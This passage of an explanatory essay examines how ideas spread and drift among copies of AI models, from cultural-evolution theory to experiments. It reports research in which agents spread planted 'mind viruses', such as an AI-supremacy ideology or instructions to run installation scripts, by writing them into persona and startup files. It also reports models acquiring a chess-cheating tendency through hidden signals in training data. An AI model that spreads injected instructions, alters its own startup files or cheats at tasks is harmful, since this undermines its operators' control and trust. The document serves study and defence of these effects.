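# How Ideas Spread, Change and Compete Among Copies of the Same Mind

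## Copied minds and evolving ideas

Ideas pass from person to person, change as people retell them, and compete for limited attention. Researchers in cultural evolution study this process, often with tools from biology. Similar questions arise about minds that are copies of one another. AI developers run thousands of instances of a single model at once, and increasingly let them exchange messages and files. Philosophers had earlier imagined copying a human brain onto a computer and running many copies of it. In either population, a discovery, a slogan or a mistake can start with one copy and spread to the rest.

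### What a copy is

A large language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. An instance is one running session of the model, and an agent is an instance with tools, such as a file editor, that works at a task over many steps. All instances of a model have the same weights but differ in their context, which is the text each one is currently working from: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the messages it has received. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agents that run on one model differ only in context and in scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools and to other agents.

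Chance adds a little more variety. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate word, and the software usually draws one at random. Two instances with the same context can therefore write different sentences. Each word becomes part of the context for the words that follow, so a small difference early on can grow into a different plan.

When someone wipes an instance's context, the instance keeps its weights but loses everything it had read and done, although files survive the wipe. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project, where they could read and write common files, send each other private messages and keep notes in a memory file. At the end of a session, the experimenters warned the agents that a wipe was coming and gave them one last turn to write in that file. An agent that restarts after a wipe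 is in much the same position as any other copy that opens the notes, so for a language model, leaving itself a reminder is nearly the same as passing an idea to someone else.

An emulated brain would be a computer simulation of a human brain, based on a scan detailed enough that the simulation thinks and acts as the person would. Nobody has made one. With such a scan, someone could start two copies that began with the same memories, skills and opinions. The copies would then diverge, because a brain changes physically as it learns. They would have no equivalent of a context wipe, so only restarting from the scan would make them identical again. After a year apart, they would resemble two people who share a past up to a certain day. Writers who try to predict what societies of emulated people would be like have to allow for this drift.

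*AGIs as collectives*, an essay about AI systems that work in large groups, argues that anyone who trains one generally capable AI will have strong incentives to run many copies of it and to connect them so that they can share what they learn. "Copy" is a matter of degree, however. A commenter on the essay ranked the possible relations between two such systems from closest to most distant: they are bit-for-bit identical, they share an earlier state of memory, they have the same network but no memory in common, or they have networks that training has made different from a common ancestor. Instances of one language model mostly stay in the middle of this scale, while emulated brains would start at the top and move down.

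Instances of one model, and emulations soon after copying, share almost everything that determines how they respond to a message, including vocabulary, general knowledge, habits of inference, and the original's gaps and false beliefs. A message that convinces one copy will tend to convince another, unless the other copy's context gives it a reason to object.

### Memes and the conditions for evolution

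In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catch-phrase, a clothing fashion or a way of making pots. Broadly, the word covers any idea, phrase, norm, goal or practice that passes from mind to mind. Dawkins gave another example in TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999). When he was about nine, his father taught him to fold a paper boat, a Chinese junk. He took the skill to school, where it spread about as fast as measles. His father had learned it at the same school 25 years earlier, during an almost identical craze.

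Some memes have features that lead people to repeat them, and those memes become common. Writers often describe memes as selfish or as trying to spread, but memes have no aims, and Dawkins was clear that this language is shorthand.

To evolve by natural selection, a population of any kind must meet three conditions, which *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Its members must vary, offspring must resemble their parents in relevant respects, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that an explanation by natural selection requires this resemblance but not any particular cause of it, so offspring can resemble their parents through teaching instead of genes.

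A population of identical minds can still meet the first condition, variation. Suppose that a team of coding agents, all instances of one model, leave advice for each other in shared notes. One agent writes, "Run all the tests before you change anything." Another agent, working on a project where the tests take an hour, changes the advice to "Run the tests for the file you are changing." This variation came from a difference in context. A third agent might reword the rule only because of randomness in how the model picks words.

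Rules are inherited because new agents open the notes, follow the rule they find there, and write it down again in much the same form at their next project. The rules spread at different rates because agents that follow the shorter procedure finish more jobs and so leave more notes for newcomers to find. Suppose each note with the old rule leads to one new note per round, and each note with the new rule leads to 1.2. If the new rule starts as one note against 99, the odds in its favour after *n* rounds are 1.2ⁿ to 99, and it overtakes the old rule in the 26th round. This happens even though no agent is cleverer or more gullible than another. The rules are the population that evolves, and the agents are their environment, like a row of identical dishes in which different bacteria compete.

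*Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to working AI agents, treating their markdown files (plain text files that often hold an agent's instructions and notes) as the genetic code. The files change at random or in response to events, and successful agents can spread all or part of their altered files. The paper also cites the July 2026 case, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, as an example of the kind of transmission Dawkins described.

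In the example of the test rule, the new rule could also spread without selection. If the model prefers narrow instructions, every agent that reads the old rule may be inclined to rewrite it as the new one. The new rule would then take over even if its notes attracted no more readers than the old ones. Someone who only counted notes would see the same rise and might well credit it to selection. Researchers have long disputed how often ideas spread this way in human culture.

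### Copying or rebuilding

For Dawkins, a meme is a replicator, like a gene. In TIME he defines it as a unit that gets copied, with occasional errors, and has some influence on its own chances of being copied. Errors have to be occasional because a useful variant that changes at every step disappears before selection can favour it. Dawkins admitted in 1976 that he was on "shaky ground" on this point, since he had changed the emphasis of the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas and blended them with others when passing them on. He responded by defining the meme as the part of an idea shared by everyone who understands it. Two biologists who explain Darwin's theory in different words still carry the same meme, because the differences in wording are not part of it.

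The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that this answer misses what happens in the listener. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that very similar items can be linked in a causal chain without being a case of memetic inheritance. True replication requires that the first item cause the second, that the two resemble each other, and that the information behind the resemblance come from the first. The last requirement fails. People are bad at drawing a random scribble from memory but good at drawing a five-pointed star, because they recognise the star and draw the one they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the point with a guest who eats a slice of Victoria sponge, then goes home and bakes a similar cake from a recipe she has had for years. The first cake led her to bake the second but supplied none of the instructions.

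*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) explains how a population's culture can be stable without faithful copying. A student who knows how to spell a word will write it correctly in her notes even if the lecturer misspells it. If most people repair or alter what they receive in the same direction, their versions will converge on particular forms, called attractors, even when each act of transmission is inaccurate.

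Their numerical illustration concerns two pronunciations of "data", "dar-ta" and "day-ta". Let *A* and *D* be the numbers of each in one time step. In the next step,

*A′* = 5*A* + 0.1*D*  
*D′* = 4*A* + 5*D*

Each pronunciation produces five more of its own kind, so neither has an advantage as a replicator. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, and the reverse rarely happens. The ratio of "day-ta" to "dar-ta" settles at √40, or about 6.3. Even if "day-ta" starts at one utterance in a thousand, it makes up 86% of the total within 40 steps. In this framework, selection is the special case where the cross terms, the rates at which each pronunciation produces the other (here 4 and 0.1), are close to zero.

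The Marginalian (2013) quotes a story from Dawkins's schooldays that fits neither position neatly. Boys at his school learned a bedtime prayer by ear from one another, without understanding it, and over the years the words decayed into nonsense. Dawkins comments that understanding would have prevented this, because the boys could have used the meaning to correct errors, as proofreading corrects DNA. That is a reasonable defence of high fidelity in memes, but it also gives Sperber's position considerable support, because a boy who restores a garbled word from its meaning is rebuilding the prayer from what he already knows.

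Defenders of memes have made different concessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested that faithful resemblance is enough, whatever process secures it, and also that some cultural items may be true replicators even if many are not. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, treat copying and rebuilding as two ends of a continuum. Parents who choose a baby's name copy one already in circulation without changing it, while somebody who tells Cinderella reconstructs the tale each time around a few memorable parts, such as the pumpkin coach. It seems right to determine by experiment where a given item falls on the continuum. *Replicate after reading* draws a distinction that experimenters can test for, between a message evoking information the receiver already had and the receiver extracting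 new information from it.

### What copies make possible to test

With people, that is very hard to measure. Experimenters don't know everything a volunteer had heard before the test, and they can't have the same volunteer hear a story for the first time twice. Copies of a language model remove both obstacles. A researcher can give one instance a message and a second instance the same context without it. If the second comes up with the idea anyway, the message was at most a trigger. The researcher can also repeat one retelling a thousand times from the same starting point and count the results, which amounts to measuring the coefficients that Claidière and colleagues had to invent.

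Experimenters have begun to use these advantages. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes chains in which the first instance reworks a text written by a human and each later instance reworks the previous one's version. If attractors exist, chains that begin with quite different texts should end up with similar ones. In preliminary results from *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through a chain of 50 agents with no assigned personality stayed exactly the same for stretches, then changed in bursts.

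Experimenters can also switch off selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that selection needs variety among items, whereas a shared habit of rewriting will shift a population even when every item starts out the same. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore includes a neutral condition without selection. An earlier experiment on cooperation among AI agents had no such condition, so biased rewriting could have produced the changes observed.

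None of this will settle how people transmit culture, since language models are a different kind of mind. Even among copies, whether ideas are replicated or rebuilt will probably depend on the channel. Duplicating a file is replication as strict as any in biology, but an agent that summarises the file from its understanding is rebuilding the ideas in it.

When a copy of the writer reads a terse or damaged note, it rebuilds the missing parts from the same knowledge and assumptions the writer had, so communication between copies ought to be unusually accurate. Those shared assumptions also let shared errors pass unnoticed. If a copy of the lecturer took the student's place, it would correct a spelling mistake that was a slip of the pen, but it would write down a misspelling the lecturer had always believed was right. In one early experiment at Anthropic, 30 agents on the same model began building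 a game together, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. The name itself did no harm, but Anthropic worries that if one such agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

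## How an idea passes from one copy to another

Copies of a language model can influence each other in two ways. One copy can write text that ends up in another's context, or it can write text that a developer later uses as training data, which changes the weights. Messages, shared files and persona files all reach a copy through its context, and they differ mainly in how much remains after the context is cleared.

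### Messages

When an agent sends a message, the software inserts the text into the receiver's context, usually with the sender's name, and the receiver can act on it in its next turn. The receiver loses the idea when its context is next wiped, unless it has written the idea down.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used messages to start their experiments on mind viruses, ideas or goals that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. In their six-agent coding project, five ordinary agents took jobs from a common queue. The sixth had a mind virus in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context), and its only tool was private messaging. Each agent had 30 turns. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers had another model rewrite the prompts over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

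At the end of a run, a judge model read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3 for how clearly it promoted the idea. Only a 3 counted as infection. The score measures what an agent would keep after a wipe, which can differ from what it did during the session. DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to its memory file in the runs on AI welfare, apparently because it used the tools poorly, so its low score there is weak evidence that the idea didn't influence it.

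The researchers also varied which agents could message each other. In one layout, the sixth agent could message everyone, so an idea could reach the whole team without any other agent passing it on. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could then contact the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the ideas in the second layout, because the agent in the middle often failed to spread them. Copies seem to adopt an idea more readily than they pass it on. Some did pass ideas on, however. In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that had started with no interest in whales sent each other specifications for software to translate whale calls.

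### Shared files and memory

A file can survive a wipe, and it can also reach several agents without its writer being present. In some of the runs on AI supremacy, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash wrote the ideology into the shared workspace and added it to a startup file that the command line reads whenever it opens. A program can also copy text without any agent understanding or endorsing it. One agent in these runs wrote a short program that pasted the ideology at the top of other files in the folder.

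Some systems are designed to keep a shared memory that stores incoming text word for word and retrieves passages when they seem relevant to a task. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the architecture itself copies the text, so a malicious instruction can spread without any agent being persuaded to pass it on.

A stored idea has no effect until it enters an agent's context. An agent may never open the file where it is stored, or may open it and treat the contents as old notes irrelevant to its current job.

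### The persona file

Some agent software removes this obstacle by loading certain files automatically. OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, inserts several files into the system prompt on the first turn of each new session, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. Hermes, another agent program, also has a SOUL.md, and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that edits to it take effect only when a session restarts. An agent that adds an idea to such a file will therefore read it again after every wipe, as part of the instructions that define its persona.

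To test how far ideas could travel this way, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a second setting, the virus chain. Each agent has an isolated workspace with an empty memory file and a SOUL.md, so messages are the only link between agents. The software wakes two agents and tells each that the other is connected. Each has ten turns and may talk to the other or ignore it. Then the software wipes the carrier's context and connects it to a new agent.

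The first agent's persona file contains only the mind virus. It meets *N* new agents in parallel sessions. After each session, a judge model checks whether the new agent's files contain the idea and would probably lead the agent to spread it when it next wakes. Agents that pass this test become the carriers for the next hop and split another *N* meetings equally. With *N* = 10 and two new carriers, each carrier meets five agents. The infection rate at a hop, *p*, is the share of meetings that produce a new carrier. The number of carriers grows when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* new agents on average.

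Some of the mind viruses in this setting told agents to carry out an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency or running an installation script. With these, the result of a meeting depended heavily on where the carrier had stored the idea:

| Carrier | Share of later carriers | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
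| First agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Idea in persona file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Idea in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers with the idea in their persona file passed it to 55% of the agents they met, compared with 17% for carriers with it in other files. At those rates, a carrier needs to meet two new agents for the idea to grow in the first case and six in the second. Most of the gap comes from carriers that never tried to pass the idea on. Among carriers that tried, the success rates were about 71% for the persona file and 55% for other files. If the other-file carriers had tried as often as the persona-file carriers, they would have passed the idea to roughly 42% of the agents they met.

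The comparison probably overstates the effect of storage, because the agents chose where to put the idea. An agent that left it out of its persona file may have been less convinced from the start. An experimenter would have to place the same text in one file or the other at random to separate the effect of storage from that of conviction. Ideas can also spread well without the persona file. Claude Haiku 4.5 was often reluctant to change its SOUL.md, and the ideological mind viruses that succeeded with it had agents create additional files and share those word for word.

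The gap might also be smaller in ordinary use. Agents in the chain had to open their memory file with a tool, but OpenClaw also loads MEMORY.md into the system prompt if the file is in the main workspace folder. An idea in the agent's notes would then be in the prompt at every start, much as one in its persona file is.

### Retraining on other copies' output

Developers often train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. If an idea enters the new model's weights this way, every instance starts with it and doesn't have to read it from a file.

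OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, a scoring system meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it.

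OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse. The model wrote more answers with creatures in them, some of those answers became examples for further training, and training on them made the habit stronger. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

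This is good evidence that a verbal habit can outlast the setting that produced it, but weaker evidence about how much the reused answers contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty scoring may have affected it directly. OpenAI also doesn't report training a version without the goblin examples for comparison.

### Hidden signals in training data

Anyone could have found the goblins by searching for the word "goblin". Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model can pick up a trait from its training data even when a reader would see no sign of it there. They called this subliminal learning.

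In the standard experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt that tells it to love an animal, such as cats. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers and ask for its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 25,800 such lists. One student named the cat 87% of the time after researchers trained only a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. When they trained all of a student's weights instead, it named the cat only 3% of the time.

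A simplified calculation shows why it helps if teacher and student start out the same. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that made it love cats. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that step and *d* is

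*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits too. A student with unrelated weights has a different matrix, so the expression is no longer a square, and the step may lead anywhere.

In the experiment with cats, the teacher has a special prompt and ordinary weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the preference passes to the student in this case. They measured how the prompt shifted the teacher's internal activity, averaged over many questions. This average shift is a steering vector, which can change a model's behaviour when added to its activity. When they added it to a model without the prompt, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the preference. When they removed it from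 a teacher with the prompt, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Training on the numbers gave the student a very similar vector.

Different models represent the same concept with different patterns of activity, so the vector that means "cat" in one model doesn't mean "cat" in another. Blank and colleagues found that steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

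However, models probably don't need to share weights for a preference to pass between them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on numbers generated by one another. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, coming from the same model no longer gave a consistent advantage. But those probabilities cover animal names, and removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, so this signal is less hidden than the one in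 the numbers.

Traits other than a taste in animals can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a tendency to tamper with chess games in order to cheat, then trained students on numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. In another test, a student trained on answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 60% correct at counting letters, while its teacher scored 95%. The student usually acquires a weaker form of the trait. Specific wording is harder to transmit, although *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a student can become more likely to produce a particular phrase if researchers steer the teacher directly instead of prompting it.

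The acquired trait may also appear only in contexts that resemble training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to favour wolves, and it mentioned them in 50% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% of an untrained model. Nief, Fu and colleagues also claim that the effect depends on low-rank adapters (LoRA), the kind of add-on that Feng and colleagues used. However, Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect by training all the weights, and Feng and colleagues found that this works but takes far more data.

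### Hidden signals in conversation

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a similar effect without any training. For each three-digit number, they told a Qwen model in its system prompt that the number was its favourite, and recorded how its preferences among animals changed. Naming 613 as the favourite, for example, made the model more likely to choose the lion. They then arranged six agents in a line, told the first to love one of these numbers and to share that love, and let each agent talk to the next. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal, with its conversation still in its context. They excluded the runs, under 1% of the total, in which an agent had already mentioned the animal linked to that number.

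The numbers that favoured lions made the first agent name the lion 427 times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. But talking about any number can change an agent's answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with randomly chosen numbers. Against this fairer baseline, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent, 5-fold for the third and 2-fold for the sixth. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a statistically significant effect in the last agent.

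The agents passed along an open enthusiasm for a number. Each copy's weights already linked that number to the lion, so the agents didn't have to communicate the link. The researchers therefore expect that in a mixed group, agents running on other models might adopt the number without developing a preference for lions.

The researchers also chose one set of numbers that made the model more accurate on a test of common misconceptions and another that made it less accurate, then passed each set along a line of three agents. The third agent's accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points between the two sets. Having the conversation at all lowered its accuracy by over 4 points with either set, so the hidden signal had the smaller effect.

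### Speed, fidelity and persistence

| Route | Time to reach another copy | What arrives | After a wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One turn | The sender's wording | Lost unless the receiver wrote it down |
| Shared file or memory | Until an agent opens it | The exact text | Remains, but an agent must find it again |
| Persona file | Until that agent's next session | The exact text, among other instructions | Returns at every start |
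| Retraining, openly or through hidden signals | Until the developer releases the new model | A tendency, often weaker than the original | Remains in the weights |
| Hidden signal in conversation | One turn | A slight bias that fades with each hop | Lost with the conversation |

A wipe erases ideas that spread only by the quick routes, so an idea that lasts has usually used more than one route. In the virus chain, an idea reaches a new agent as a message and survives the wipe as a file. Agents often reword a message before passing it on, so it can change each time. The mind viruses that lasted longest included instructions to copy the text exactly.

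An idea that spreads through context also has to be accepted by one agent at a time, and any of them can refuse it. Retraining is slow, but it changes every instance of the new model, including those that would have rejected the same idea in a message. Its effects are also harder to reverse. The owner of an infected agent can delete a few lines from its persona file, but by the time OpenAI had traced the source of the goblins, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company resorted to adding an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

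## How an idea is distorted as it is passed on

An agent usually changes a message very little when rewording it for the next agent. But each agent rewords the previous agent's version, and copies of one mind tend to make the same kinds of changes. After enough rewordings, the message may reflect the copies' habits more than what its author meant.

### Serial reproduction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought this process into the laboratory in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a text and wrote it out from memory, a second person read that version and did the same, and so on. Bartlett called the method serial reproduction, and today's transmission chains come from it. When his English readers passed on "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, they left out much of what seemed strange to them and turned the canoes into boats.

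Later experiments with people have found similar patterns. Retold material becomes simpler and more uniform, and it loses expressions of doubt and links to the original source, according to a summary in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026).

Each version in a chain has exactly one reader, so selection can't explain a steady trend.

### What identical learners converge on

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such a chain ends up. In their model, each learner forms a hypothesis *h*, for example about which language other people speak, after receiving some data *d* from the previous learner. Before that, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability *P*(*h*). The data change this to

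*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*),

where *P*(*d* | *h*) is the probability of those data if *h* is true. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these new probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds *h* approaches the prior, *P*(*h*). The first message eventually makes no difference.

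This happens because the first message is a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every step. Once each hypothesis *h* occurs with its prior probability *P*(*h*), it continues to do so. Each message *d* then occurs with probability *P*(*d*), and averaging *P*(*h* | *d*) over all the messages gives *P*(*h*) again.

The proof assumes that all the learners have the same prior and learn in the same way. This is an idealisation for people, who all have different backgrounds, but it is nearly true of copies with similar instructions. The prior includes anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, so an agent's persona file would count as part of it.

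The proof also assumes that a chain can move from one hypothesis to another. If two languages have nothing in common and nobody makes mistakes, each learner adopts the previous one's language, and the chain keeps its first language forever.

The outcome is different if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages where each learner hears one utterance. Suppose the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%, the languages agree about half of all objects, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. If learners pick at random, the first language's share settles at 60%. If they always choose the more probable language, its share settles at about 95%, as it would for any prior between 50% and 95%. Even a weak preference can therefore become almost universal. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*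 (2025) proposes a way to tell which of these patterns a language model follows in a given task.

Experiments support the general result. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes one in which people learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, and their answers became the examples for the next person. Whatever relationship the chains started with, they settled within one to four generations on a straight line in which both quantities rise together. Other researchers found similar behaviour in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule, since the effect requires only imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction.

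Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, built chains of this kind with GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the researchers asked again using that age. In chains of 12 steps, the predictions settled after about 2 steps for lifespans and 11 for film earnings, and the results looked much like those from human chains.

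The researchers also tested whether priors found this way could predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions about cause and effect. The predictions correlated with its answers at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one. A flat prior, which treats all possible strengths of a cause as equally likely, did almost as well, at 0.85 and 0.72. The chains clearly settle, but these results are only modest evidence that they settle on the expectations GPT-4 uses elsewhere.

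Better communication can slow or prevent the loss. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that, in one simple kind of learning, a chain can stay close to its original message if each learner receives enough examples from the one before. Requiring learners to use what they are taught also helps. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites experiments in which artificial languages degenerated along a chain unless the learners had to communicate with them.

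Developers who train each new model on text from the last one create a slower kind of chain. Zhu and Griffiths describe how models in such a chain can forget improbable events, an effect researchers call model collapse. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions an unusual idea, and a developer trains the next model on a random sample of a thousand texts. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the idea, in which case later models have nothing to learn it from.

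### A worked example

The coding agents' testing rule can serve as an example again. Call "Run all the tests" form A and "Run the tests for the file you are changing" form B. Suppose that an agent that reads A writes B 10% of the time, while an agent that reads B writes A only 2% of the time. Each note has exactly one reader, who writes the next note. If *a*ₙ is the probability that the note says A after *n* hops, then

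*a*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*a*ₙ + 0.02(1 − *a*ₙ) = 0.02 + 0.88*a*ₙ.

A chain that starts with A therefore has

*a*ₙ = 1/6 + (5/6) × 0.88ⁿ.

After 10 hops, A's share is about 40%, and it eventually settles at one-sixth, or about 17%. In general, A's final share is the rate at which B turns into A, divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which A turns into B.

If half of the agents have the opposite bias and each hop goes to a random agent, each form turns into the other 6% of the time on average, so A settles at 50%.

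| Hops | Identical agents, starting from A | Identical agents, starting from B | Mixed agents, starting from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 64% |
| 20 | 23% | 15% | 54% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% | 50% |

The starting point's influence fades as fast in the mixed group as in the identical one. In both, the difference between chains that started with A and chains that started with B shrinks by 12% at each hop. But the mixed group's errors go in both directions and cancel, while the identical agents' errors mostly go the same way and compound. The errors cancel completely only because the two halves of the mixed group are the same size. If a quarter of the agents had the opposite bias, A's share would settle at one-third.

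The bias is easy to miss in a test of a single hop, where 90% of the A notes and 98% of the B notes come through unchanged. It becomes obvious only over many hops. Mixing in other minds helps only if their biases are different, and language models from different companies may share many biases because they learn from much of the same text.

### Telephone games with language models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers passed 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, along chains of 50 instances of the same model. They used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, and gave each chain one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination of text, model and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.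 Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

To look for attractors, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial score:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If *s* is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full, and if *s* is 0, they disappear. The researchers defined an attractor's strength as 1 − *s* and its position as *I*/(1 − *s*), the score at which a text would stop changing. In the testing example, 10 hops give *s* = 0.28 and *I* = 0.12, so the attractor has a strength of 0.72 and a position of 17%, which is A's final share.

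The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but their definition counts even a very weak pull as one, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest when agents had to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and it quickly fell almost to zero. Models sometimes pulled texts in opposite directions. For example, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

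The first hop was often a poor guide to the rest of the chain. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first hop, but after nine hops Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. The scores can't show whether the stories became alike, because two texts can be equally polite and equally long but have nothing else in common.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked which details survived as a news article passed through chains of 100 instances of Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a 195-word article about a plan to renovate libraries and marked 26 items in it, such as names, dates, figures and quotations. At each hop, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Over 100 runs, an average of 8.8 items (34%) survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 hops, and by the end the article had shrunk to about 50 words.

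The name of the city survived in every run, but half of the hedges were gone after one handoff between agents. A councilman's warning that the budget was likely to grow could therefore become a statement that it would. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader restored almost none of what had been lost.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 hops they were all around 4.4. The confident texts had become more cautious, whereas human retelling tends to remove doubt. The texts that started out assertive still finished slightly higher on average than the hedged ones, at 4.54 compared with 4.29.

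The chains also changed how texts presented disagreements. One text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one of the three remained at the end. Agents often replaced the debate with a framework of principles or pillars. They seldom took a side, so a reader checking only for political slant could miss the change.

Some of these losses follow from the instruction, because an agent told to share the important parts will leave others out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that the opposite instruction, to relay a message as accurately as possible, may make the chain look more faithful than it would otherwise be. The paper therefore repeats a telephone game with 15 agents, telling them simply to relay the message. The convergence in assertiveness is harder to attribute to instructions, since no agent was told to use a moderate tone.

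### When a model talks to itself

The model's own habits have even more influence when a chain has no task. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues looked for text that makes a model produce the same text again by repeatedly giving a model its last answer as its next prompt. They counted a run as settled once identical answers recurred at regular intervals. The median run took 13 steps to settle with a small Qwen model and 21 with TinyDolphin, another small model.

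Mistral 7B, the largest of the three, lasted 191 steps on average. It kept the general meaning but swapped words, such as writing "vital" for "essential". The researchers suspect that it learned in training to rephrase whatever it receives. The idea hardly changed, though an experimenter looking for exact repetition would call this a failure to copy.

Stenzel and colleagues also made a "soup", a small pool of texts shared by different models. At each step, a randomly chosen model replaced one text with its response to that text and another from the pool. With five random texts, Qwen and TinyDolphin soon produced versions only about two characters apart. Many were about a balanced lifestyle or the model's willingness to help, though no one had put either subject in the pool.

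Larger models have attractors of this kind too. The best-known is the "bliss attractor" of Claude 4, in which conversations between instances of the model fill with talk of consciousness and resonance. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something similar when they let six agents, running on two Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro, post freely on a simulated social network. The agents' posts tended toward consciousness, digital souls and continuity, so mixing models from two companies evidently did not cancel that bias.

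### How ideologies changed in the virus chain

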